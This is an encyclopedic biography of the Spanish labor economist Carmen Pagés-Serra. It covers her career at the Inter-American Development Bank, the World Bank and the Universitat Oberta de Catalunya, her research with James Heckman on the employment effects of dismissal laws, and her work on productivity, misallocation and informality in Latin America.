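# Carmen Pagés-Serra: labor economist and former head of the Inter-American Development Bank's Labor Markets Division

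## Education and career

Carmen Pagés-Serra is a Spanish labor economist who has spent most of her career studying jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean. She is an associate professor at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya (UOC), an online university in Barcelona, and heads its unit for labor market research. Before that she worked for about 24 years at two development banks in Washington, nearly all of them at the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), where she led the Labor Markets Division from 2009 to 2020. Her books include *Law and Employment* (2004), on labor regulation, which she edited with the Nobel laureate James Heckman, and *The Age of Productivity* (2010). Her recent research is on technology and the demand for skills. She publishes as Carmen Pagés, and some catalogs drop the accent.

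### Training and first years at the IDB

Pagés earned a master's degree in economics at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona and then a doctorate at Boston University. She lectured at Boston University in 1994 and 1995, according to the online economics series IZA World of Labor. In 1995 she also taught at a summer school in Bulgaria on market economics for East and Central Europe.

She completed her doctorate in 1996. The Universitat Oberta de Catalunya's *Carmen Pagés* page lists her thesis as *Business cycles, unemployment and welfare in contractual economies* and her supervisors as the macroeconomists Russell Cooper and Paul Beaudry. A "contractual economy" is a model economy in which firms and workers set wages and employment in advance by contract. The title suggests that she trained in macroeconomic theory before turning to Latin American labor codes.

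By December 1996, Pagés was writing for the IDB's Office of the Chief Economist. The bank, founded in 1959, lends mainly to governments. It describes itself on the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data's *Inter-American Development Bank* page as the leading source of development finance for Latin America and the Caribbean, and says it also provides grants, technical assistance and research. It has 48 member countries, 26 of which were borrowers when Pagés arrived.

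In *La legislación laboral en el proceso de reformas estructurales de América Latina* (1996), written in her first year at the bank, Pagés and her colleague Eduardo Lora counted the economic reforms that governments in 26 countries had made since the mid-1980s. Twenty-three countries had carried out deep trade reforms, 24 had appreciably liberalized their financial sectors, and 14 had sold state companies worth more than 1% of national output in a single year. Only five had significantly changed their labor laws: Argentina, Colombia, Guatemala, Panama and Peru.

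This was odd because the region's governments had usually reformed during crises, when the old arrangements had become too costly for everyone, and a crisis should also expose the problems of a rigid labor market. Lora and Pagés argued that the laws bound employers less than they appeared to. Employers could hire people off the books or replace staff so often that nobody became expensive to dismiss. Inflation also cut real wages, even where law or custom kept nominal wages from falling. Unemployment and real wages therefore deteriorated less in the crises than other indicators did, and the five countries that did reform their labor laws acted when unemployment was fairly low. Politics also hindered reform because the people who stood to gain had nobody to represent them, and governments had no good way to compensate those who would lose.

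The paper both described labor reforms and advocated more of them, acknowledging that to ask why there had been so few is to believe that more were needed. Its count establishes that labor law lagged behind, but showing that changing the law would have created jobs takes data on what happened to workers and firms when a law did change. Two years later, *Ties That Bind* (Márquez and Pages 1998) reviewed the region's rules on hiring, firing, overtime, social security contributions, minimum wages and collective bargaining, and examined how they affected the labor market.

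### Formal and informal employment

Hiring off the books is so common in the region that labor economists who study it divide all employment into formal jobs, which comply with labor law and social security rules, and informal jobs, which do not. A bank clerk with a registered contract and employer pension contributions has a formal job, while a cleaner paid in cash at the end of the day, with no contributions, has an informal one.

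Writers sometimes define the formal sector by firms instead of jobs. On the IDB's *Laura Ripani* page, Ripani, a labor economist who later held Pagés's post at the bank, describes it as well-established firms that respect labor laws and provide benefits. She expects that most young people entering the region's labor market will not find jobs in the formal sector. The two definitions mostly cover the same people, but they can differ because a registered company may employ some staff off the books.

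In a 2017 article for IZA World of Labor, Pagés wrote that informal work made up more than half of employment in Latin America and the Caribbean, and an even larger share in Africa and South Asia. The IDB's *Labor Markets and Pensions* page puts labor informality in Latin America and the Caribbean at 58%.

With a share that large, familiar statistics are less informative and familiar policies less effective than in a rich country. The IDB puts the region's unemployment rate at 8%, but people with no unemployment benefit or severance pay can seldom afford to stay out of work for long. Many of them take whatever informal work they can find, so they aren't counted as unemployed. A pension based on past contributions does little for someone who has contributed for only a few years, and by the bank's figures two in five older people in the region lack enough resources to get by.

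Compliance also adds to labor costs. Lora and Pagés found that contributions for social security, health, family and unemployment programs exceeded 30% of the direct wage in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Uruguay, and were between 15% and 30% in eight other countries. Employers who hire informally avoid these contributions, and workers who doubt they will ever receive a pension may not object. A law that gives formal workers more protection can therefore also reduce the number of formal jobs. In much of her later research, Pagés tries to measure how often this happens and by how much.

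### To the World Bank and back

Pagés worked at the IDB before she went to the World Bank, but short biographies often reverse the order. The *Carmen Pagés* page of the IZA, a research network in Bonn of which she is a fellow, says she was at the World Bank "prior to joining" the IDB. The IDB's own *Carmen Pagés* page also places her World Bank years, 2004 to 2006, before she joined the IDB.

Her own publications, including the papers of 1996 and 1998, rule this out. The title page of *The Cost of Job Security Regulation* (Heckman and Pages 2000) gives her address as the IDB's Washington headquarters and lists an IDB email account. The introduction to *Law and Employment*, released as a working paper in December 2003 (Heckman and Pagés 2003), gives the same address. The front matter of the finished book, published in August 2004 (Heckman and Pagés 2004), describes her as a senior research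 economist in the IDB's research department. Front matter can be a few months out of date, but the earlier papers leave no doubt. She had been at the IDB for more than seven years when she left for the World Bank.

Pagés-Serra worked at the IDB before she joined the World Bank. The list of her policy posts at IZA World of Labor starts in 2004 and omits that earlier work. Lists like this are probably why some people mistake the World Bank for her first employer after Boston.

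She was a senior labor market economist at the World Bank. In 2006 she returned to the IDB's research department as principal research economist, a post she held until 2009. She led work there on *The Age of Productivity* and other editions of *Development in the Americas*, the bank's annual flagship publication.

### Chief of the Labor Markets Division

In 2009 Pagés became chief of the Labor Markets Division, which some biographies call the Labor Markets and Social Security Division or Unit. The job differed from work in the IDB's research department, which studies economic trends, advises the bank's management and oversees its databases. The department's economists write for governments and other economists, and they don't run projects. An operational division like this one also does research, but it prepares loans too and has to make sure the borrower carries out the work they pay for.

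A recent job advertisement, the IDB's *Specialist/Senior Specialist Social Protection and Labor Markets*, describes this process. Staff first discuss a country's problems with its government. They design an operation with the public body that will carry it out, and bring in the bank's specialists on financial controls and environmental effects. They negotiate the terms and submit the documents to the bank's Board of Directors for approval. They then supervise the work, resolve problems, and evaluate the results.

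The IDB's investment loans pay for particular projects, while its policy-based loans support a government's budget once the government has made agreed policy changes. Its technical cooperation supplies expertise, often as a grant. In June 2025, well after Pagés had left, the bank approved a US$7 million investment loan to Belize for job placement and for training in priority sectors.

Job placement, which the bank calls labor intermediation, matches job seekers with employers who have vacancies, mostly through public employment offices. The division argues that many people fail to find good jobs because they don't know what is available, or because nobody has matched their skills to what employers want. Training is for people who lack those skills. The division also advises governments on how to extend pensions to more people and keep the schemes solvent, which is hard when most workers contribute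 irregularly or never. Pagés wrote a book on that problem, *Better Pensions, Better Jobs* (2013), with Mariano Bosch and Ángel Melguizo.

According to the speaker's biography on the OECD's *Carmen Pagés* page, she directed a portfolio of job orientation, placement and training projects worth more than US$500 million. This figure measures the lending she was responsible for, not how many people found work as a result. It is undated, so it could be the value of the projects running at one time or the total over her years as chief. Her job also included pensions, which the OECD description omits. According to BBVA OpenMind's *Carmen Pagés* page, she led "the knowledge and operations agenda in employment and pensions".

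Pagés-Serra is no longer chief of the Labor Markets Division, although her World Economic Forum and World Bank pages still list her in that post. The best evidence for when she left comes from her employer, the IDB, which lists her as chief until September 2020. Her IZA World of Labor profile gives her dates in the post as 2009 to 2017, but it also lists chief as her current position. Her article on that site appeared in March 2017, so the profile was probably written that year, with 2017 entered as the end of the range.

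Laura Ripani succeeded Pagés as chief of the division sometime after Pagés left in September 2020. Santander Asset Management's *Laura Ripani* page lists her as chief and New Energy Events' *Laura Ripani* page lists her as a former chief, but neither gives a starting date. Ripani now represents the IDB Group in Mexico. The OECD's *LACRP Social Inclusion Summit* page lists David Rosas Shady as acting chief.

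By August 2025 the bank was recruiting for a Social Protection and Labor Markets Division, according to its advertisement for a *Lead Specialist in Social Protection and Labor Markets*. Ibarrarán signs as the division's chief in *IA y tecnologías emergentes en beneficio de los Ministerios de Trabajo*. The division has had several chiefs since Pagés and now has a different name and a wider remit, so a biography that calls her the current head of the Labor Markets Division is out of date.

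### At the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya

Pagés now teaches and does research in UOC's economics and business department and belongs to its Digital Transformation and Governance Research Centre. Her page on RePEc, an index of economics papers, wrongly lists her as still at the IDB and gives UOC as the source of her 1996 doctorate, which she earned in Boston. RePEc also lists *Education inequalities in Latin America and the Caribbean*, a 2023 paper she wrote with Raquel Fernández, Miguel Székely and Ivonne Acevedo.

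She also directs the university's Labour Market Research and Analysis Unit (UPAL), a team of six that includes economists, data analysts and education researchers. According to the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya's *Carmen Pagés* page, the unit aims to supply timely information on the skills employers want, with a regional focus, so that the university can adjust its courses and students can plan their careers. This work addresses a concern similar to that of the IDB's training projects, but her clients are now university faculties, students and Catalan firms instead of national governments.

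Much of the unit's work is based on data about occupations and skills extracted from online job advertisements. For each UOC faculty, the unit produces interactive reports that compare what its degree programs teach with what employers ask for in the advertisements. Students and graduates can use a second tool, Professional GPS, to explore occupations, see which skills are in demand for them, and get suggestions for relevant training. The unit also studies the demand for micro-credentials, which are certificates for short courses, and helps the university design them.

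The unit's main product outside the university is the Barometer of Skills and Occupations in Catalonia, which it runs with PIMEC, an association of small and medium-sized Catalan businesses. The barometer tracks which occupations, skills and other requirements employers in the region ask for, and the unit regularly publishes reports based on it.

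## What dismissal laws cost: the research with James Heckman

Job security provisions are legal rules, such as advance notice and severance pay, that raise the cost of dismissing a worker. In 1996 Pagés argued for looser labor laws without much evidence of what loosening them would do. She and Heckman then coordinated an IDB research network to find out. Economists studied the region's recent reforms country by country, mostly with survey data on individual workers and firms.

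In 2000, Heckman and Pagés summarized the early results and added their own comparison of countries in a paper that also appeared in the first issue of the journal *Economía*. The finished country studies came out in 2004 as *Law and Employment*, with a long introduction by Heckman and Pagés. Several findings changed between the two publications, including the main estimate of how much these laws reduce employment.

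### Why theory leaves the answer open

When sales fall, a firm that owes several months' wages to everyone it dismisses will keep some workers it would otherwise have let go. When sales recover, it will hire fewer people than it otherwise would, because it may have to pay each new worker severance in the next downturn. Dismissal costs therefore raise employment in recessions, lower it in booms, and reduce turnover in both, but they can either raise or lower average employment.

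In simulations by the economists Giuseppe Bertola and Samuel Bentolila, a firm's average employment tended to rise with firing costs. But Heckman and Pagés explained that this result depends on the model's assumptions. If booms are short, for example, firms have more reason not to hire, and the effect on employment gets worse. The simulations also left out firms that had yet to open. Hugo Hopenhayn and Richard Rogerson included them in a model of the US economy and found that existing firms kept more workers but fewer new firms opened, so total employment fell. In principle, the law could have no effect if workers accepted lower wages in return for the promise of severance.

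Theory is clearer about who gets the jobs. Severance usually rises with years of service, so recent hires, who tend to be young, are the cheapest to dismiss.

### The job security index

Heckman and Pagés calculated, in monthly wages, what an employer should expect on the day of hiring to pay for dismissing the worker later. Earlier researchers had mostly ranked countries by the strictness of their dismissal laws. A ranking can place Bolivia above Brazil, but it doesn't measure the size of the difference. Others had used the severance due after ten years, which ignores every other length of service.

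For each year of service, multiply the chance of dismissal in that year by the notice and severance then due. Discount the result, because a distant payment matters less to an employer today, and add up the years:

$$\text{Index}=\sum_{i=1}^{T}\beta^{i}\,\delta^{i-1}(1-\delta)\,(b_i+s_i)$$

Here $\delta$ is the probability of staying in the job for another year, $\beta$ is the discount factor, and $T$ is the maximum length of a job in years. $b_i$ and $s_i$ are the notice and severance due after $i$ years. Where severance differs between justified and unjustified dismissals, $s_i$ is a weighted average of the two amounts.

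In an invented example, a job can last three years, the worker has a 0.9 chance of staying each year, and the discount factor is 0.95. The law requires one month's severance pay for each year served but no advance notice.

| Year of dismissal | Chance of dismissal | Discount | Severance due (months) | Expected cost (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.950 | 1 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.903 | 2 | 0.162 |
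| 3 | 0.081 | 0.857 | 3 | 0.208 |

The total is about 0.47 monthly wages, or two weeks' pay.

For the real index, Heckman and Pagés allowed jobs to last up to 20 years, discounted at 8% a year, and assumed that 12% of workers leave each year in every country, a rate taken from the United States. Bolivia's actual turnover partly results from Bolivian law, so using it would have mixed up the law with its effects. On these assumptions, a law that requires only one month's notice comes to 0.59. The formula treats every departure as a dismissal, although many workers quit.

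At the end of the 1990s the index was 0 for the United States, 1.14 for Germany, 1.79 for Brazil, 3.16 for Spain and 3.38 for Chile. Bolivia had the highest value of the 36 countries, 4.76. The United States scored zero because the index counts only what statutes require, though employers there can face expensive lawsuits. Chile scored higher than Argentina and Mexico, despite its reputation for flexible labor markets, because the index leaves out unions, which were stronger in the other two countries, and because Chile's cap on severance applies only after many years of service and so makes little difference.

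For the 2004 version, Heckman and Pagés added data from the 1980s for richer countries, corrected some entries, and calculated the cost of social security contributions separately. They also added seniority pay, which employers in six Latin American countries owe when a job ends, usually regardless of who ended it. In Brazil, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru, employers deposit about a month's pay into an account for each worker every year. Adding seniority pay raised Brazil's figure from 1.79 to nearly 13 months, while Chile's stayed at 3.38.

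Whether Brazil is stricter than Chile depends on whether seniority pay belongs in the index. Heckman and Pagés left it out in 2000 because employers make the deposits whether or not they dismiss anyone, which still seems a good reason. Their results for Nicaragua changed even more. In the 2000 paper, they reported that the country's 1996 reform cut dismissal costs by more than three months' wages, but in the 2004 introduction, they reported that it raised them.

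### What happened when countries changed their laws

Colombia's 1990 reform made severance cheaper for employers and allowed more temporary contracts. In *The Effect of Job Security Regulations on Labor Market Flexibility*, Kugler (2004) compared formal workers, whom the law covers, with uncovered informal workers before and after the reform. Both groups faced the same economic conditions, so the reform probably caused any change that appeared only among formal workers.

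Formal workers began to leave jobs and find new ones faster than informal workers did. In the 2000 summary of her results, the rate of leaving a job rose 6.4% more for formal workers. Exits from unemployment into formal jobs rose 5.9% relative to exits into informal ones. The patterns were similar in industries that compete with imports and industries that don't, so Colombia's trade reforms are unlikely to explain them.

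But informal workers are a doubtful control group, because the reform may have affected them too. Cheaper dismissal gives informal firms a reason to register. If the firms that register have less turnover than other informal firms but more than formal ones, average turnover rises in both sectors, so comparing the two understates the rise among formal workers. Some of that rise would also come from the newly registered firms, with no change in how established firms behave. Kugler's result is therefore good evidence that the reform had an effect, but weaker evidence of its size.

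Her estimates for unemployment are harder to use. Heckman and Pagés reported that the reform lowered unemployment by 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points, while Kugler's abstract attributes 10% of the fall in unemployment to it. Both can be true only if unemployment fell by 13 to 17 points, but Colombia's urban rate averaged only about 12% in the 1980s and 1990s. In an earlier version, *The Incidence of Job Security Regulations on Labor Market Flexibility and Compliance* (2000), Kugler also found that the reform partly explained rising unemployment in the late 1990s. This fits the theory that firms that can dismiss workers cheaply hire more in booms and fire more in recessions.

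Mauricio Cárdenas and Raquel Bernal studied Colombia with a different method and found no change in how quickly firms adjusted their workforces. They measured how closely employment in one period followed employment in the period before. Heckman and Pagés distrusted this method because employment also changes slowly when good or bad economic conditions last, regardless of the law.

The largest estimates of job losses come from Peru and Argentina, where researchers followed firms over time. Before 1991, a Peruvian worker dismissed without proven cause could choose between getting the job back and receiving three months' wages per year of service, up to a year's pay. Reforms in 1991 and 1995 cut the severance to one month's wages per year of service, and the government raised it to one and a half months in 1996. Jaime Saavedra and Máximo Torero estimated that between 1987 and 1990 a 10% rise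 in dismissal costs reduced long-run employment by 11%. For later years in Peru, and for Argentine manufacturers in a study by Guillermo Mondino and Silvia Montoya, the estimated loss from the same rise was between 3% and 6%.

These figures are hard to believe. Argentina's index was about three months' wages, so a 10% increase is roughly nine days' pay, spread over a job that may last years. That should reduce employment far less than a 10% increase in wages, which Mondino and Montoya estimated would reduce it by 3.5% to 9.4%.

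Both teams measured dismissal costs partly by how long workers had been in their jobs, which Heckman and Pagés saw as a likely cause. When a firm stops hiring, its average worker has been there longer, so weak employment raises measured dismissal costs. Holding length of service fixed in the Argentine data made the effect smaller. Both teams also missed jobs at new firms, which could bias the results the other way. For Peru after 1994, the text of the 2000 paper describes an effect that grew again, but its summary table reports none.

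Pagés's own country study was of Chile. In *Who Benefits from Labor Market Regulations?*, she and Claudio Montenegro used household surveys from 1960 to 1998, a period in which Chilean governments both weakened and strengthened job security. The 1990 law, for instance, raised maximum severance from five months' pay to eleven. Pagés and Montenegro looked at whether the gaps between groups of workers changed along with the rules, which removes the effect of anything that affected all workers equally in a given year. They also allowed for booms and recessions affecting some groups more than others.

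Stricter dismissal rules were associated with lower employment among young and unskilled workers and higher employment among older and skilled ones. Other changes that mainly affected the young, such as longer schooling, could still distort the comparison. In their earlier version, the elasticity for total wage employment was −0.12 (standard error 0.24), which is not statistically different from zero. Edwards and Cox Edwards, in *Economic Reforms and Labor Markets*, likewise found no significant effect of Chile's job security reform on total unemployment.

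In Brazil, the 1988 constitution raised the penalty for dismissal from 10% to 40% of the money in the worker's severance account. Ricardo Paes de Barros and Carlos Corseuil estimated manufacturers' demand for labor month by month from 1985 to 1998 and found that the reform had not changed it.

Their results on turnover are less clear. According to the 2000 summary, formal workers who had been in their jobs for two years or more became less likely to leave, as theory predicts, but according to the 2004 introduction, they became more likely to leave, and only newer workers became less likely to. Heckman and Pagés suggested that the law could explain this. Brazilian workers could collect the account and the penalty only if the firm dismissed them, so those with large balances had good reason to get themselves fired.

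### The comparison across countries

For the best-known estimate in the 2000 paper, Heckman and Pagés related employment rates to the job security index, using 114 observations from 28 countries in Latin America, the Caribbean and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries). After allowing for economic growth, national income and the makeup of the population, they found that each extra month of expected dismissal cost went with an employment rate 1.8 percentage points lower. For an average Latin American country, that implied a loss of about 5.5 points. The estimated loss for young people was almost 10 points.

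Pagés and Heckman's three estimates of the relationship were similar, ranging from 1.4 to 1.8 points. But the estimate based only on changes within countries was not statistically significant. The other two also compared countries with each other, so they could also reflect differences other than severance rules between countries such as Norway and Bolivia.

In 2004 they repeated the analysis with 417 observations from 38 countries, and the overall negative effect of severance pay disappeared. Their colleagues David Bravo and Sergio Urzua had pointed out that adding Chile alone to the original sample substantially changed the conclusions. Leaving out Brazil or Peru also changed the estimate. The new estimate for Latin America was so imprecise that it was consistent with anything from a loss of nearly three points of employment per month of severance to a gain of more than three.

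For the OECD countries, Heckman and Pagés found a significant loss of 2.6 points per month of severance. With another standard method, the estimate shrank to 1.0 and was no longer significant. The only consistent harmful effect came from payroll contributions, which were associated with lower employment.

Heckman and Pagés made this fragility a main theme of their introduction. The dataset contained only 13 changes in job security law, nine of them in Latin America, so a single country could sway the result. They concluded that economists should rely on data about individual workers and firms instead.

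### Do insiders gain and outsiders lose?

Heckman and Pagés argued in both publications that job security laws help insiders, who have protected jobs, at the expense of outsiders, who are looking for such jobs. The evidence is strongest for young people, mainly because of the Chilean surveys. The 2000 regressions are consistent with those surveys, but they come from the sample whose main result later did not hold up. The 2004 regressions covered only total employment and unemployment.

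The evidence on women conflicts. Stricter rules were associated with lower female employment in Chile, but with higher female employment in the 2000 regressions for Latin America. Heckman and Pages still listed women among the losers. In Colombia, Kugler found that turnover rose most among younger workers, workers in large firms and more educated workers, though the more educated are not obvious outsiders.

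Dismissal laws plausibly benefit insiders, but the studies measure that benefit poorly. They mostly show that protected workers leave their jobs less often, without separating dismissals from resignations. Some of those workers may be staying in bad jobs because other firms aren't hiring, which is not a gain for them.

Heckman and Pagés also did not put a value on job security itself, which could make a law worth having even if it eliminates some jobs. Severance may be the only income a dismissed worker has in a country without unemployment insurance. In 2000 they wrote that they were concentrating on costs and did not regard the benefits to protected workers as small. But they also called job security provisions "extremely inefficient" as a way of protecting incomes, which is a judgment about benefits as well as costs.

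Pagés and Heckman recommended replacing job security with other kinds of income protection. That may be right, but they also explain in their 2004 introduction why governments had not done so. Severance laws cost the treasury nothing, while countries with weak tax systems struggle to pay for social insurance.

### The dispute with Richard Freeman

The labor economist Richard Freeman wrote in 2000 that labor market institutions have large effects on distribution but "modest hard-to-uncover effects on efficiency", and many economists agreed. Heckman and Pagés replied that this view relied on unemployment figures, which miss people who stop looking for work. Pagés and Montenegro had found this pattern in Chile, where young people left the labor force when stricter rules reduced youth employment, and youth unemployment did not rise significantly.

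The reply is good, but it doesn't settle the matter. Studies of rich countries also disagreed about employment. Edward Lazear had found that severance pay reduced employment, but the effect was no longer significant when John Addison, Paulino Teixeira and Jean-Luc Grosso reworked his analysis. In Heckman and Pagés's own 2004 regressions, the effect on total employment also looked hard to uncover, much as Freeman had described.

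By then they were relying on the country studies, which they said showed a large negative effect on employment. That overstates the evidence, because only the Peruvian and Argentine studies found large job losses, and both have the measurement problem described above. The Brazilian study found no effect on labor demand, the Chilean estimate for total employment was insignificant, and a study of three Caribbean countries was inconclusive. The evidence is stronger for effects on turnover and on which workers have jobs.

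The economists Petrin and Sivadasan also found the existing evidence largely inconclusive. In *Job Security Does Affect Economic Efficiency*, they blamed statistical methods that could easily miss a real effect. For a better test, they used census data on Chilean manufacturers from 1979 to 1996 to measure the gap between what an additional worker earns for a firm and what that worker costs. Firing costs widen this gap, because firms keep workers they would otherwise dismiss and pass up others they would otherwise hire.

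In *Effective Labor Regulation and Microeconomic Flexibility*, Caballero, Cowan and colleagues used data on industries in 60 countries and found strong evidence that labor regulation slows firms' adjustment to change. This supports Heckman and Pagés on efficiency, but it doesn't show that the laws reduce the total number of jobs. When firms adjust slowly, workers stay longer in firms that have less use for them, which can lower productivity even if employment doesn't fall.

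## Productivity and informal work in Latin America

After *Law and Employment*, Pagés shifted her focus from employment to productivity. A country can employ nearly everyone and still be poor if most people work in firms that produce little with their labor and equipment. In *The Age of Productivity* (2010), the IDB flagship report she edited, she and her coauthors argued that low productivity is Latin America's main economic problem. They partly blamed governments for taxing formal jobs and unintentionally subsidizing informal ones.

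### Who wrote the book

Twenty-five people contributed to the book's twelve chapters. Pagés writes in the Spanish edition, *La era de la productividad*, that she directed the project and worked on four chapters. She wrote the introduction with Eduardo Lora, the chapter on services with help from Carlos Ludena, the chapter on firms with Matías Busso and Lucía Madrigal, and the chapter on taxes with Alberto Chong. Christian Daude and Eduardo Fernández-Arias wrote the chapter that compares the region's productivity with that of the United States. Some catalogs overstate her contribution. The entry for *Safe and Sound Social Policy* (2010), the chapter on social programs, lists only Pagés, but Juan Pablo Atal and Hugo Ñopo wrote it.

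The book covers trade, credit, taxes, social protection, support for small firms, innovation and industrial policy. It leaves out education and regulation to concentrate on less studied influences on productivity. The omission of regulation is surprising because Pagés had spent much of the previous decade working on labor regulation.

### Measuring total factor productivity

Output per worker is easy to calculate, but it rises whenever workers get more machines or more schooling. Total factor productivity is the output that the measured amounts of capital and labor do not explain. To calculate it, economists assume a production function, which is a formula for how inputs combine into output. A common one is:

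$$Y = A\,K^{\alpha}(hL)^{1-\alpha}$$

$Y$ is output, $K$ is capital, $L$ is the number of workers and $h$ is a measure of their education. The weight on capital, $\alpha$, is often about one third. $A$ is total factor productivity, which economists can't observe directly, so they measure the other terms and solve for it.

Suppose workers in a country have as much education as Americans but one eighth as much capital each. With $\alpha$ at one third, the lack of capital alone would cut output per worker to half the American level, because the cube root of one eighth is one half. If output per worker is instead a quarter of the American level, the country's total factor productivity must be half that of the United States. Raising it to the American level would double the country's output without new machines or schools.

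The book's main estimates use the same reasoning. *The Age of Productivity* (2010), the Inter-American Development Bank's newsletter summary of the book, put the typical Latin American country's total factor productivity at 52% of the US level in 2005, with Chile highest at 77% and Honduras lowest at 31%. Income per person in the region had fallen from a quarter of the US level in 1960 to a sixth. Using its existing capital and workers as efficiently as the United States did would have doubled the region's income, to a third of the US level.

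In "Face-to-Face with Productivity" (2011), an article in the IMF's magazine *Finance & Development*, Lora and Pagés estimated that Latin America's income would have been 54% higher if its productivity had grown as fast as that of the United States since 1960. The region's income would then have stayed at a quarter of the US level.

These numbers are consistent with each other, but the newsletter contains an error about Chile and Costa Rica. It gives their productivity as about 75% of the US level and their missing increase in income as therefore 25%, but going from 75 to 100 is an increase of a third.

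The bigger difficulty is that $A$ is a residual, so it picks up every error in the other terms. The estimates rely on years of schooling, so if children learn less in a year of school in Honduras than in the United States, the resulting lack of skills looks like inefficiency. The calculation also can't identify causes. Pagés and Lora expected higher productivity to attract more investment and education, so some of the region's shortage of capital may result from low productivity. Investment could also raise productivity, since new machines often bring new technology.

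The pattern has nevertheless lasted. Later figures from the Inter-American Development Bank show that labor, schooling and physical capital all grew faster in Latin America and the Caribbean than in advanced economies from 1960 to 2019. But the region's productivity grew by 0.06% a year, against 1.4% in advanced economies and 2.3% in emerging Asia. Over those 59 years, productivity rose by about 4% in the region, while it more than doubled in advanced economies and nearly quadrupled in emerging Asia.

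### Capital and workers in the wrong firms

A country whose firms have good technology can still have low total factor productivity, which economists have often treated as a measure of technology. This happens when less productive firms hold capital and workers that more productive ones could use, a problem called misallocation. In *La era de la productividad*, a course module based on the book, Lora and Pagés-Serra compared such an economy to a team of star athletes playing out of position.

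Pagés and her colleagues detected it using data on individual firms and a method from the economists Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow, who also advised on the book. Suppose one more worker would add $20,000 a year to the value of one factory's output but only $10,000 at another. Moving a worker from the second factory to the first would add $10,000 a year to national output. Each move narrows the difference, because each additional worker adds less to a factory's output than the one before. In an efficient economy, all such moves have already happened, so an extra worker or machine adds the same value at every firm. The more these values differ among firms in the same industry, the more output the country is losing.

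Productivity differs a lot between firms in Latin America. In Mexican manufacturing, the least productive tenth of firms need four times as much capital and labor per unit of output as the most productive tenth. Pagés and Lora estimated that better allocation within the region's manufacturing sector could raise that sector's productivity by about 50% to 60%. In *Economic development and growth in Latin American and Caribbean countries*, a review of the book for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Huynh (2020) presents this as a gain in aggregate productivity, but the estimate in the book's introduction is for manufacturing.

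Even the United States would gain 40% by this method, according to Lora and Pagés-Serra. No real economy reaches the ideal, so it is more useful to ask what a country would gain by allocating resources as well as the United States does. Dividing each country's potential output by the American figure gives much smaller gains:

| Country | Gain in manufacturing output from ideal allocation | Gain from matching US allocation |
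|---|---|---|
| United States | 40% | 0% |
| El Salvador | 57% | 12% |
| China | 86% | 33% |
| Mexico | 95% | 39% |

On the same basis, the regional gain of 50–60% shrinks to 7–14%. That would still be worthwhile, but it would close little of a productivity gap of nearly half.

Measurement error can also look like misallocation. If a survey misses half of a firm's machines, the firm's return on capital appears very high, and the calculation implies that it should have more capital. A shop that hides sales from the tax authority may also hide them from the census, and so look less productive than it is. Some real differences between firms are harmless too. A firm that has just won a big order will have too few workers for a few months, however well the labor market works. Comparing Latin American countries with the United States removes these problems only if they are equally common in both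 places, which is doubtful because so many Latin American firms operate off the books.

The book also makes an estimate that does not use the Hsieh and Klenow method. In the United States, 54% of firms have ten or fewer workers, compared with 84% in Argentina and more than 90% in Mexico and Bolivia. With the same resources, a Latin American firm with more than 100 employees typically produces twice as much as one with 10 to 19. If Latin American manufacturing had the same mix of firm sizes as the United States, and firms of each size stayed as productive as they are, the sector's productivity would almost double in the countries with suitable data.

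But this assumes that the new medium-sized firms would perform like the existing ones. Many of the existing firms probably grew because they were well run, and combining ten struggling workshops would not produce another well-run firm.

### Why unproductive firms survive

Pagés and her coauthors argued that public policy often protects weak firms that competition should force to shrink or close. Uneven taxation was one of their main examples. Of 17 Latin American countries studied, 13 had simplified tax regimes for small firms and two exempted such firms altogether. The simplified regimes save owners a lot of paperwork, but a firm loses the benefits when its sales or payroll pass a limit. A small Peruvian company that exceeded the limit would lose half its profits, and an Argentine one would lose a quarter, so owners have good reason to stay small. Tax officials also concentrate on large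 companies, which discourages them from investing and growing.

Large firms also evade taxes. Huynh cites the book's finding that 48% of large registered firms pay no taxes, though the share is higher among smaller ones.

Scarce credit has a similar effect because good firms can't borrow to expand and weak ones can't borrow to modernize. Finance & Development cites a Colombian study in which a 14% increase in credit to small businesses raised their productivity by 50%. The gain seems too large to come from credit alone, since banks prefer to lend to firms that are already improving.

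Pagés's own study of Brazil, with Luis Catão and Fernanda Rosales, is more convincing. Between 2004 and 2008, credit to formal firms rose from 15% to 24% of national output, and the share of workers with formal contracts rose from 38% to 45%. Formal employment grew fastest in the industries that depended most on outside finance. The economic boom could have caused both increases, but it would not by itself explain this difference between industries. Banks usually require borrowers to comply with tax and labor law, so cheaper credit gives firms a reason to register.

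More recently, the Inter-American Development Bank cited an estimate that misallocated credit may have cost Brazil up to 39% of its national output. The bank said credit is misallocated because established and unproductive firms get preferential loans while innovative ones struggle to borrow.

According to the book, services had the most room for improvement. They employ about 60% of the region's workers, compared with 20% in industry, and output per worker is 85% below the US level. Overall growth in output per worker would rise from 1.5% to 1.8% a year if manufacturing productivity grew as fast as in East Asia, and to 3.1% if services productivity did. Pagés and Lora estimated that reallocation could raise productivity in Mexican and Brazilian retail by about 260%.

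These figures show where productivity is low, but not why. They measure output per worker, so a street vendor with no equipment counts as unproductive even if she uses what she has well. Millions of people went into retail because they couldn't find better jobs. Closing their stalls would raise average productivity in retail, but it would raise the country's output only if other firms hired the vendors.

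Some of the book's estimates for individual policies are also modest. For example, a 10% cut in freight costs would raise the productivity of manufacturing plants by 0.5% in Brazil and 0.7% in Chile. Nobody has shown that correcting the policies the authors criticize would come close to doubling income.

### Informality and the cost of social insurance

The argument about social programs begins with the payroll contributions that Pagés and Lora had described in 1996. These contributions discourage formal hiring when workers value the benefits at less than their cost. Suppose a formal job pays 100 and requires contributions of 30 for pensions and other insurance, but the worker values the insurance at only 10. The job costs the employer 130 and is worth 110 to the worker. If they agree on an informal job at 115 instead, the employer saves 15 and the worker gains 5.

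Workers in poor families doubt that they will ever collect a pension, and they may also need the money now. If workers valued the benefits at their full cost, they would accept lower wages in return, and the contributions would not discourage formal hiring.

Only about one in three workers in the region had social security coverage when the book appeared, so governments had created separate free programs for the others. These programs help people who need them but can also make informal work more attractive. If the informal worker in the example also gets free insurance worth 8, the gain from avoiding a formal job rises from 5 to 13. Pagés and Lora described a vicious circle in which informal firms stay unproductive, wages stay low, and governments respond with more programs for informal workers.

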